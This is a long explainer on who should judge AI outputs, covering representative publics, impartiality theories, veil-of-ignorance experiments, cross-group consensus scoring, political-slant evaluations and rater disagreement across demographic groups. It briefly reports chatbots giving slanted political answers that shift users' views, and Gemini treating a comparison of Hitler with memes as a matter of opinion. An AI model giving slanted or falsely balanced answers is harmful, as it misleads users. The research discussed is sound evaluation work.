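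The method gives everyone an equal say about which values are wiser, so it draws on both standing and judgement. But as with the search for moral experts, people who aren't wise may not recognise wisdom in others. The stories are also a weak point, because an AI model writes them and could, with a little skill, make either value look more mature. OpenAI had not committed to acting on the results of this or the other grant projects.

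### Which public?

The organisers of each trial chose the target population before the public had any say. *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that its team chose Americans partly because several of the researchers lived in the United States and knew the country. That is a sensible way to plan an experiment, but it doesn't give Americans a special right to decide how a chatbot talks to everyone else.

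A representative sample of the public includes people who never use a chatbot but are still affected by its answers. When a user asks how to keep track of a partner's phone, for example, the partner has at least as much at stake as the user. A company might prefer to ask its users instead, because they know the product and its defaults shape their conversations every day.

The citizens of one country share laws and a public debate, which makes them a natural choice to judge a chatbot that a national health service offers its patients. They are a less obvious choice for a product that people use worldwide. About a third of the participants in OpenAI's 2025 study lived in the United States. A sample of 1,000 people in proportion to the world's population would include about 40 Americans and two people from Senegal. Those two would have little influence on how the prompt about polygyny was judged,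 even though they would probably know the most about it. Coyne notes that some people want minorities to have influence even when they would ordinarily be too few to have it.

Another answer is to include everyone a decision affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything, because nearly anyone could be affected. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 giving people power in proportion to their stakes. On a prompt about polygyny, women in polygynous marriages would then count for more than a curious student in Chicago. But someone has to measure the stakes, and people who disagree about a norm often disagree about whom it harms.

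The choice of population can decide the outcome. In another *CoVal* prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One criterion in the short rubric is that the chatbot should affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. A Dutch panel would probably rate that criterion much higher than a Kenyan one. A worldwide panel might reject it, and a panel of gay adults who grew up in religious families might consider it the most important criterion.

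A vote can't settle which of these panels to ask, because someone would first have to decide who could vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A developer therefore can't justify its choice of public by appealing to the public's authority, and has to give moral reasons of its own.

OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. Dutch and Kenyan parents could then receive different advice without either group having to outvote the other. But the parent would presumably choose the default, and the child, who may have the most at stake, would have no say.

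## What impartiality means and how it is tested

The child in that example has to hope that whoever picks the default will be fair to other people. So do most people a chatbot affects, because no feedback pool can include everyone. Impartiality therefore matters whoever does the judging. Impartiality in one evaluator, a whole pool or a model's outputs doesn't guarantee it in the other two.

In the town with a large church and a small one, ten members of the large church may each mean to be impartial and hold every joke to the same rule, yet recognise an old slur only when it concerns their own church. As a group, they then let through more insults to the small church. Conversely, partial people can reach a fair result together, as opposing lawyers often do in court.

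An impartial pool can also leave a model partial, because evaluators can choose only among the answers they see. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, which chatbot answers they preferred. In every country, preferences ranged widely between traditional and secular values. The 21 models they tested gave almost entirely secular answers in English. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, which is usually the most that evaluators see, only about 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. Suppose a religious user says he is struggling with a loss, and all four answers tell him that healing takes time. Religious evaluators can't record that they would have preferred an answer that mentioned his faith, however well the pool represents them.

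Outputs can be impartial even if the evaluators aren't. A contractor who dislikes the small church may still follow an instruction to treat both churches alike.

### Imagined judges

Philosophers have mostly asked what would make a single judge impartial. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith described a man who can't sleep because he will lose his little finger tomorrow, but who would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save his finger. Smith thought this was because people learn to look at their own conduct as an impartial spectator would. This spectator understands what everyone involved feels, and sympathises with them, but has no stake in the outcome.

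An evaluator from the large church could use this method by asking how a joke would sound to a well-informed bystander who belongs to neither church. But the evaluator has to imagine this bystander, who may therefore share the evaluator's prejudices.

Roderick Firth set out stricter requirements in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). His observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine all of them at once, has no particular interests or passions, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being. For Firth, calling an act right means that such an observer would approve of it. No real evaluator meets these conditions, but they can help diagnose a bad judgement. The evaluator may have lacked a fact, failed to imagine someone's situation or had something to gain. Richard Brandt objected that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently.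 If he was right, even perfectly impartial evaluators might disagree about how an AI system should weigh candour against comfort.

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls imagined someone choosing principles without knowing which person in society they would turn out to be, a condition Rawls called the veil of ignorance. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* lists what Rawls's choosers don't know about themselves or others, including status, race, gender, assets, abilities and education. Because the choosers have no way to favour themselves, even selfish people must consider everyone's position, so this approach doesn't need a perfect judge.

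Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what such people would choose. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, and so picks whatever gives the highest average. Rawls thought that his choosers had no basis for estimating their chances and would make the worst position as good as possible. If $u_i$ measures how well person $i$ fares, the two rules are

$$\text{Harsanyi: maximise } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i \qquad\qquad \text{Rawls: maximise } \min_i u_i$$

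(Rawls measured how people fare by goods such as income and opportunity, and meant his rule for the basic institutions of a society.)

Telling evaluators to judge as if they could be anyone doesn't settle which answer they should prefer. Suppose four people show a chatbot their first novels. Blunt criticism would help three of them and crush the fourth, leaving them at 8, 8, 8 and 1 on a ten-point scale, while gentle criticism would leave all four at 5. Harsanyi's chooser would want a blunt chatbot because the average is 6.25 instead of 5, but a chooser who followed Rawls's rule would want a gentle one because the worst-off writer gets 5 instead of 1. Harsanyi thought Rawls's rule was absurdly cautious because anyone who took it seriously could never cross a street.

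Another worry is that the veil hides too much. *Unit 5*, a textbook chapter on justice, accepts that the veil on its own ignores too much of the real world, but defends it as a check on bias from personal concerns. In the earlier example about sharing phone locations, the evaluator who had lived with a controlling partner would have to set aside the experience that let her see the danger. But Rawls lets his choosers know general facts about society, so she could first tell the others what she knows. They could then judge the chatbot's advice as if they might be in her place.

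### An experiment with the veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) turned the thought experiment into five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees for money, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three players were really computer programs. The participant chose which of two principles an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. It could help the players who had started with the least, or collect as many trees as possible by working on the densest fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, while the others found out afterwards.

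In four of the five studies, people who chose behind the veil were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off. The veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6 in the second study, which would turn an even split into 72% against 28%, and by 2.2 to 9.3 in the other three. It had no clear effect in the fifth study, in which the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. People may need a description in words before they start thinking about fairness.

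The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Most people who had chosen the largest harvest and now stood to lose by it abandoned that choice, whether they had made it behind the veil (29% kept it) or not (33%).

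Weidinger and colleagues found little evidence that people make such choices simply to insure themselves against a bad field. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and left–right politics for 1%. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51%. But they gave the explanation after choosing, and someone who has just decided to help the worst-off will naturally call that fair.

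The experiment appears to favour Rawls's prediction over Harsanyi's, but it offered only the two extremes. The researchers note that people in some earlier experiments liked a compromise that guaranteed everyone a minimum and then maximised the total. The harvest was also worth at most £1.50, and almost all the participants lived in the United Kingdom.

The more important limit for choosing evaluators is that the veil hid only one fact. Everybody in the game wanted trees and differed only in their fields. An evaluator who judges religious jokes knows her own religion and can't forget it while judging them. Developers can still hide smaller things from evaluators, such as which company's model wrote an answer.

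### Balancing partial people

A developer that can't find impartial evaluators can try to balance partial ones, for instance by choosing equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Their biases cancel out if they are equally strong and point in opposite directions. But if a pool has five members from each of two churches, and they approve only of jokes about the other church, the vote on every joke is tied and the tie-breaking rule decides every outcome.

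Another approach is to require approval from every group, whatever its size. A simple way to do this is to work out the share of each group that approves of a rule and multiply the shares together. Suppose one group makes up 70% of a pool and another makes up the remaining 30%:

| | Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Approval in the whole pool | Product of the group shares |
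|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 90% | 40% | 75% | 0.36 |
| Rule B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

Rule A has more support overall, but rule B has the higher product, which is the chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, would both approve. Choosing B means accepting a rule that 35% of the pool doesn't approve, compared with 25% for A. The argument for B is that A's burden falls mostly on the smaller group, which has less than a third of the members but accounts for 18 of those 25 percentage points. In the town with two churches, jokes about either church would score 1 × 0 = 0, so neither set would pass, even in a pool with nine members of one church and one of the other.

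Polis, the voting website that supplied the public's principles for *Collective Constitutional AI*, calls this product "group-aware consensus". For a statement $s$ and a set of groups $G$, it is

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Polis groups people by how they vote rather than by asking which group they belong to. It places those who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and then divides the map into clusters. The American participants formed two clusters, and their statements scored between 0.04 and 0.96, with a median of 0.70. To enter the constitution, a statement needed a score of about 0.72, which neither rule in the table would have reached. A statement could reach that score with 85% approval in both clusters, or with 100% in one and 72% in the other.

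Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, has a similar aim but uses a different calculation. Users rate whether a note is helpful, and the system predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $f_u f_n$ is how well the note's viewpoint matches the user's. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness beyond what shared viewpoints explain, and X publishes a note if this number is high enough. In a simplified case, half the users have a viewpoint of +1, half have a viewpoint of −1, and the average rating is 0.5. If everyone on one side finds a note helpful and nobody on the other does, viewpoint explains all the ratings and $i_n$ is 0. If 90% of each side find it helpful, viewpoint explains none of the ratings and $i_n$ is 0.4.

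Cross-group scores depend on how people are divided into groups. If each cluster had contained the same mix of the two groups in the table, rule A would have had 75% approval in both clusters and rule B 65%, so A would have won by 0.56 to 0.42 even though nobody's vote had changed. Finding the groups from people's votes prevents an organiser from choosing a division that suits it, but the organiser still influences the result by choosing what people vote on.

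### Political slant in a model's answers

Developers and researchers often test whether AI outputs on politics are impartial. Slanted outputs can influence people. When researchers at the University of Washington gave Democrats and Republicans a politically biased version of ChatGPT to help with political decisions, both groups tended to move towards the chatbot's side.

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people from both parties to judge whether models were slanted. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements comparing anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that members of both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the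 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a slant in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which came closest to neutral.

These results are hard to dismiss because Democrats and Republicans agree. Republicans might call anything to their left biased, but Democrats have no such motive to call an answer left-wing. One model, for example, argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant and thought the answers were better. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) reports a later round in which Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to unslanted answers. People rated Grok the most left-leaning model, although its owner, Elon Musk,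 often complains about "woke" AI.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The questions on the US border range from an angry liberal one about racist militarisation to an equally angry conservative one about an invasion. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions pulled the answers away from objectivity more than angry conservative ones did.

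OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses with no political content, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political responses could show signs of bias and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) measures whether a model is equally helpful to both sides. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for the Democrats' approach to healthcare and another to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both answers and decides whether one is better or both are about equally helpful. It judged the answers about equally helpful in 97% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% and 94% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude, Grok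 and Llama ran with their companies' standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably affect the result.

GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs and agreed with Claude on 92% of them. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* gives the agreement corrected for chance as 0.55. This implies that the two would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance, because most pairs pass. In a similar test, people agreed with one another 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one answer was polite but barely addressed the request. The graders differed most on Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on which model graded it.

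Grok did well on Anthropic's test and badly with Hall's respondents. Both results could be right, because a model can write equally good arguments for either party and still show a preference for one of them.

### How the test affects the result

Test conditions that seem unrelated to politics can also change the outcome. In June 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported on a test by the *Washington Post*. The newspaper asked each model more than two dozen questions and requested 30-word answers, according to *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026) in the Hungarian business daily *Világgazdaság*. Journalists noted whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. ChatGPT's model gave a right-leaning argument only once, whereas Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing network Gab says it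 built on conservative principles, argued for the left twelve times as often as for the right, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun of the test on two models with fewer and fewer of the newspaper's conditions. The share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell at each step:

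| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's instructions | about 80% | 38% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

One of the fringe questions was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The newspaper counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would say no.

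On a stricter measure, which also counted any preference between the two sides, the rerun still found that 73% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least slightly left, compared with 30% of Claude's. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model did most of this scoring, though the essay's author checked some of it by hand.

Scores on Anthropic's own test have since risen nearly to the maximum. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run news site, reports that Anthropic announced a score of 99% for its three Claude 5.5 models on 14 October 2026. The site couldn't find out how many pairs Anthropic had used or which model had graded them. In the site's own small test, a grader from outside Anthropic judged two of these models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm a 99% score,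 because a model that was even-handed only 92% of the time would still pass all 36 about once in twenty attempts.

Most of these tests measure balance between American parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a Swedish study in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. The researchers compared the texts with the positions that Swedish parties took in the 2026 election. Most models were near the middle and favoured no party, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. The Swedish and American tests are too different to compare directly, but a model that is centrist by Swedish standards could easily be left-wing by Texan ones. Public healthcare, for example, has conservative supporters in many countries outside the United States.

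### Who pays the judges

Hall objects to OpenAI and Anthropic using their own models to decide what counts as biased, and compares this to letting students grade their own exams. A grader trained on the same kind of data, under the same policies, may share the faults it is meant to detect. Hall adds that AI graders often disagree with the public about whether an answer is slanted. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19% of far-left content but only 2% of far-right content.

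Human evaluators have interests too. For example, a contractor who hopes for more work from a company has a reason to report fewer faults. This does little harm when the contractor's job is to apply the company's rules, but it matters when the company presents the contractor's verdict as independent.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that auditors' impartiality matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, examined factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they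 inspected polluted less. An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund. Rechecking would be harder, because no instrument can measure whether an answer about abortion was slanted.

Evaluators who are independent of the developer can still have conflicts of interest. Physicians who write rubrics may favour answers that send people to physicians, and lawyers may favour answers that tell people to hire a lawyer, even if they sincerely believe in the advice. Researchers can also have financial ties. Hall, for example, discloses paid advisory work for Meta and for a16z crypto, an investment firm, on matters unrelated to his research. Disclosing such ties lets readers judge the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

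Governments aren't disinterested either. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes a Trump administration executive order that limited federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality". The order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a financial reason to accept one side's view of what is neutral.

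### Facts, and people in neither camp

Balancing opposing views can conflict with telling the truth. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed the answer, but scores that reward agreement across groups can produce the same kind of mistake. Suppose 95% of one group and 30% of another approve of a chatbot saying that vaccines don't cause autism, while 60% of each group approve of it saying that people disagree. A score that multiplies the two groups' approval rates would give the accurate answer 0.285 and the evasive one 0.36.

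Tests of slant can have a similar fault. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* argues that scientific evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines can lead a model to conclusions that Americans regard as liberal. If so, some of the slant people perceive may be accuracy. Accuracy can't explain all of the perceived slant, because Hall and his colleagues mostly asked about conflicts of values such as the death penalty, which facts alone don't settle.

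A reasonable response is to use balance for questions of value and evidence for questions of fact. Hall proposes something close to this, and wants developers to document when their models stay neutral and when they assert a conclusion. Someone still has to decide which kind of question each one is, and people who disagree about vaccines will often disagree about whether the matter is settled.

A balanced test can also overlook people who belong to neither camp. OpenAI drew its topics partly from the main American parties' platforms, so a bias against Jehovah's Witnesses or Roma could easily go unnoticed. Ceren Budak warns in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased* that companies' decisions can introduce biases beyond partisan politics. Cross-group scores have the same weakness when a group is too small to form its own cluster. If 20 members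 of a small church belong to a cluster of 500 people, a joke that all 20 find hateful loses only four percentage points of approval there.

Agreement between the camps can make this worse. Before the American Civil War, Northern and Southern politicians repeatedly compromised over slavery, and many voters on both sides accepted the terms. Enslaved people had no vote. Smith's spectator would have had to consider what they felt, and anyone choosing behind the veil would have had to consider that they might be enslaved themselves. A developer can ask its evaluators to do the same for any rule that both camps like, although it can't make them forget who they are.

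## How far evaluators differ, and whether demographics explain it

The choice between the four positions depends partly on how much evaluators disagree, and about what. A developer could recruit whoever was available if people of every age, sex and country judged AI outputs alike. But if people differ in ways that those traits don't capture, a pool could match the census perfectly and still leave out a common view.

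### Measuring agreement

Counting how often two evaluators give the same verdict can overstate their agreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, compared two automatic filters that a large American technology company was considering for a workplace chatbot. The filters gave the same verdict on 87% of 7,795 questions, many of them controversial, but largely because both let most questions through. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.09, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

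For human evaluators, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of people and doesn't require them all to judge the same items. It compares the disagreement that researchers observe, $D_o$, with the disagreement they would expect if they shuffled all the verdicts at random, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Suppose two evaluators judge ten jokes. Both find seven acceptable and one offensive, and they disagree about the other two, so they disagree 20% of the time. Of their 20 verdicts, 16 are "acceptable" and four are "offensive". Two verdicts drawn at random would differ about 34% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.34, or 0.41. If the two had instead agreed on four acceptable jokes and four offensive ones, they would still agree 80% of the time, but alpha would be 0.62, because verdicts drawn at random would differ more often. On a rating scale, alpha can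 also count a gap between 2 and 9 as a larger disagreement than a gap between 8 and 9.

A low alpha doesn't show why people disagree. If 100 evaluators judged jokes about the two churches in the earlier example by tossing coins, alpha would be about 0. It would also be about 0 if 50 of them approved every joke about the large church and none about the small one, while the other 50 did the reverse. The developer could learn what each group objects to only from the second set of ratings.

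### Error, ambiguity and values

Suppose 60 evaluators call a joke about religion offensive and 40 don't. Some may have clicked the wrong button. Others may have been unsure whether they were being asked about their own reaction or how church members would feel. The rest may have understood the question and disagree about whether it is all right to mock religion.

Kraus and Kroll argue that the likely reason evaluators disagree depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement means someone made a mistake. Describing an ambiguous image leaves some room for reasonable disagreement. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on people's experiences and beliefs, and in this case they want researchers to record the disagreement instead of resolving it.

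They recommend first removing as much error as possible with clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions. A small pilot can then show whether better wording would settle the remaining disagreements. They also warn against defining everything in advance. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked so hard to make their coders agree about violence on television that the coders reached close agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

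Kraus and Kroll took 50 questions on which the two filters disagreed and asked 80 people whether each called for an opinion or a value judgement. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.21), even though everyone had practised and passed an attention check. They then averaged the answers and recommended the stricter filter, because most people thought most of the questions did call for one. That is a sensible way to choose a filter, but averaging discards the disagreement that they say researchers should keep.

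A developer could learn more by asking the same people again a few weeks later, with clearer wording. Careless mistakes will tend to change between rounds, and clearer wording should reduce confusion, but differences in values should remain.

Some evidence suggests that error accounts for the smaller part of disagreement between evaluators. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two collections of preference judgements in which evaluators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of these cases purely to error. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). But some of the disagreement that isn't error comes from ambiguous prompts or differences of taste, such as whether people like short answers, rather than from differences in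 values. Developers have much less reason to preserve disagreement over length than over religion.

### Studies that find group differences

Most safety datasets contain three to five ratings of each conversation, which is too few to compare groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 100 ratings of each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Each of 123 Americans judged every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The researchers recruited people from every combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They later dropped 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

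*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed these ratings together with a companion set from India and the United States. It found that combinations of race, gender and age had a major influence on ratings. For example, the gap between men's and women's ratings might be wide in one ethnic group and narrow in another. The influence of demographics also depended on how harmful the conversation was.

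*GRASP* (2023) compared how well the members of each group agreed with one another and with everyone else. Its summary scores for group differences in the DICES ratings were 1.05 for age, 1.07 for gender, 1.14 for race or ethnicity, and 1.26 for gender and race together. The last figure came from white men, and there were very few of them, since only 25 white people, men and women combined, remained in the pool. Each man judged 350 conversations, which shows in detail how these men rate but not how white men in general do. Which group agrees most internally also depends on the statistic used. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino evaluators agreed with one another most on one measure, and white evaluators on two others.

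Studies of AI-generated images also find group differences. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* covers 630 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. The groups differed significantly in how severe they judged harms to be, and the size of the differences varied with the type of harm. The pattern was unlike the one earlier research had found for text, so a developer can't assume that groups that disagree about a chatbot's text will also disagree about images. *Whose View of Safety?*, which used 1,000 prompts, calls demographics "a crucial proxy" for people's viewpoints on AI-generated images.

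*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) measures which chatbots people prefer rather than what they consider unsafe. The project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom from 22 groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models from a set of 28. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked a winner or a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities.

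Age divided people most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

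Ranks can exaggerate such differences because many of the lower-placed models were almost level, so a small change in how often people preferred a model could move it several places. Chance also affects ranks, but it should have affected political groups about as much as age groups, since each group supplied a similar number of comparisons (between 1,848 and 2,636). So the larger shift for age is probably real.

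But older and younger people may have disagreed mostly about what makes an answer pleasant to read, and little about values. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information. When Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which was better overall.

HUMAINE also couldn't detect combined effects of demographic traits like those in the DICES ratings, because its statistical model adds up separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics. The researchers didn't test gender or education. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and stands to gain if developers decide they need demographically balanced samples.

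### A study in which groups looked alike

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found much smaller differences between groups. With the help of an AI model, they wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with one action that expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and one that went against it. Ten people chose the better action in each dilemma. In total, 550 people, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, made about 23,000 choices. In one dilemma, a manager who is terrified of layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally frightened team, and 90% of people said to hide it.

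Men chose the empathetic action 43% of the time and women 41%. Americans and people from England both chose it 42% of the time. All four groups chose the assertive action 49% of the time. Age groups differed most on empathy. People aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% for older groups.

These averages could hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose half the dilemmas concern colleagues and half concern relatives. If women always chose empathy for colleagues and never for relatives, and men did the opposite, both would have a rate of 50% without agreeing on a single dilemma. This extreme pattern is unlikely, but men and women in the study may still have favoured empathy in different situations, even though they chose it about equally often overall.

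Although the groups had similar averages, individuals disagreed, and some dilemmas split them almost evenly. The 25 AI models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested gave much less varied answers. When people were evenly split, a model asked the same question repeatedly recommended the same action more than 90% of the time, on average.

### Predicting one person's judgement

A group's average may also be a poor guide to its individual members. Assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. For example, even if white evaluators are more likely, on average, to call a sentence in African American English toxic, a particular white evaluator may not.

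In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much demographics help to predict individuals' judgements. They used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans on whether comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan were toxic. Their basic model learned each person's habits from that person's earlier judgements. They then added a component shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a check, they also built a version with random groups of the same sizes.

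The real groups didn't improve predictions significantly and did no better than the random ones. For women, the basic model scored 62.2 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 62.3 when it used real gender groups and 62.4 when it used random groups.

This is a demanding test, because the model already knew how each person had judged other comments. If a man has objected to 20 insults, knowing his age adds little. Demographics might still help when the model hasn't seen a person's earlier ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 ratings of texts from five datasets, including DICES. The ratings covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and safety.

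The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to predict how a given person would rate a text. One version received only the text. Others also received the person's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary identification number that let the model link one person's ratings of different texts.

For evaluators whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the model's predictions somewhat, and an ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no real difference. Most of the benefit of demographics came from evaluators whose combination of characteristics was unique. If only one evaluator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her just as an ID number would. For evaluators with no ratings in the training data, adding demographics to the text barely improved predictions.

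The model could have missed a real pattern, especially in DICES, which had only 104 evaluators. After the researchers set some of them aside for testing, the model had very few examples of each combination of race, gender and age. Lack of data is a weaker explanation for the sentiment dataset, which had 1,481 evaluators and gave the same result. All the evaluators in the five datasets lived in the United States, so the study can't show whether country matters. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge an earlier study in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

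### How both can be true

Groups can differ reliably on average even when most of the variation is between members of the same group. Suppose people rate how harmful a chatbot's answer is from 0 to 10. In each of two equally large groups the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of people are within two points of their group's average. The younger group's average is 5.0 and the older group's is 5.6. The two curves overlap almost completely:

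| Rating | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 16% | 10% |
| 3 to 5 | 34% | 29% |
| 5 to 7 | 34% | 38% |
| 7 to 9 | 14% | 20% |
| Above 9 | 2% | 4% |

With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of 0.6 in the averages would almost never arise by chance. Yet if a developer picked one person from each group, the older person would give the higher rating only 58% of the time. The share of all the variation in ratings that comes from the difference between the groups is

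$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/4}{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/4+\sigma^2}=\frac{0.09}{0.09+4}\approx 2\%$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two averages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each group. The other 98% is variation among people of the same age group. A study that compares averages will correctly report a difference between old and young, while a study that predicts individuals will correctly report that age is almost useless.

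*GRASP* reports a similar pattern in a dataset other than DICES. Evaluators aged 18 to 30 agreed with one another only slightly more than with everyone else (0.115 against 0.107, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Those aged 30 to 50 agreed with their own age group a little less than with everyone else (0.089 against 0.104).

A small difference in averages can still affect a developer's decisions. The average for both groups together is 5.3, so the average from a pool of only younger people would be 0.3 too low. With ten people in the pool, this hardly matters, because chance differences in who is recruited typically move the average by about 0.6. With 1,000 people, chance moves it by only about 0.06, but the 0.3 error remains. A balanced make-up therefore matters more for a large pool than for a small one, at least if the developer wants an average. If the developer blocks every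 answer with an average above 5.2, a pool of 1,000 younger people would wrongly let this one through.

The gap between groups also grows towards the extremes. In the table, 24% of older people and 16% of younger people give a rating above 7, and older people are about twice as likely to give one above 9. So a developer that asks only whether anyone finds an answer seriously harmful may see a larger difference between groups than one that compares averages.

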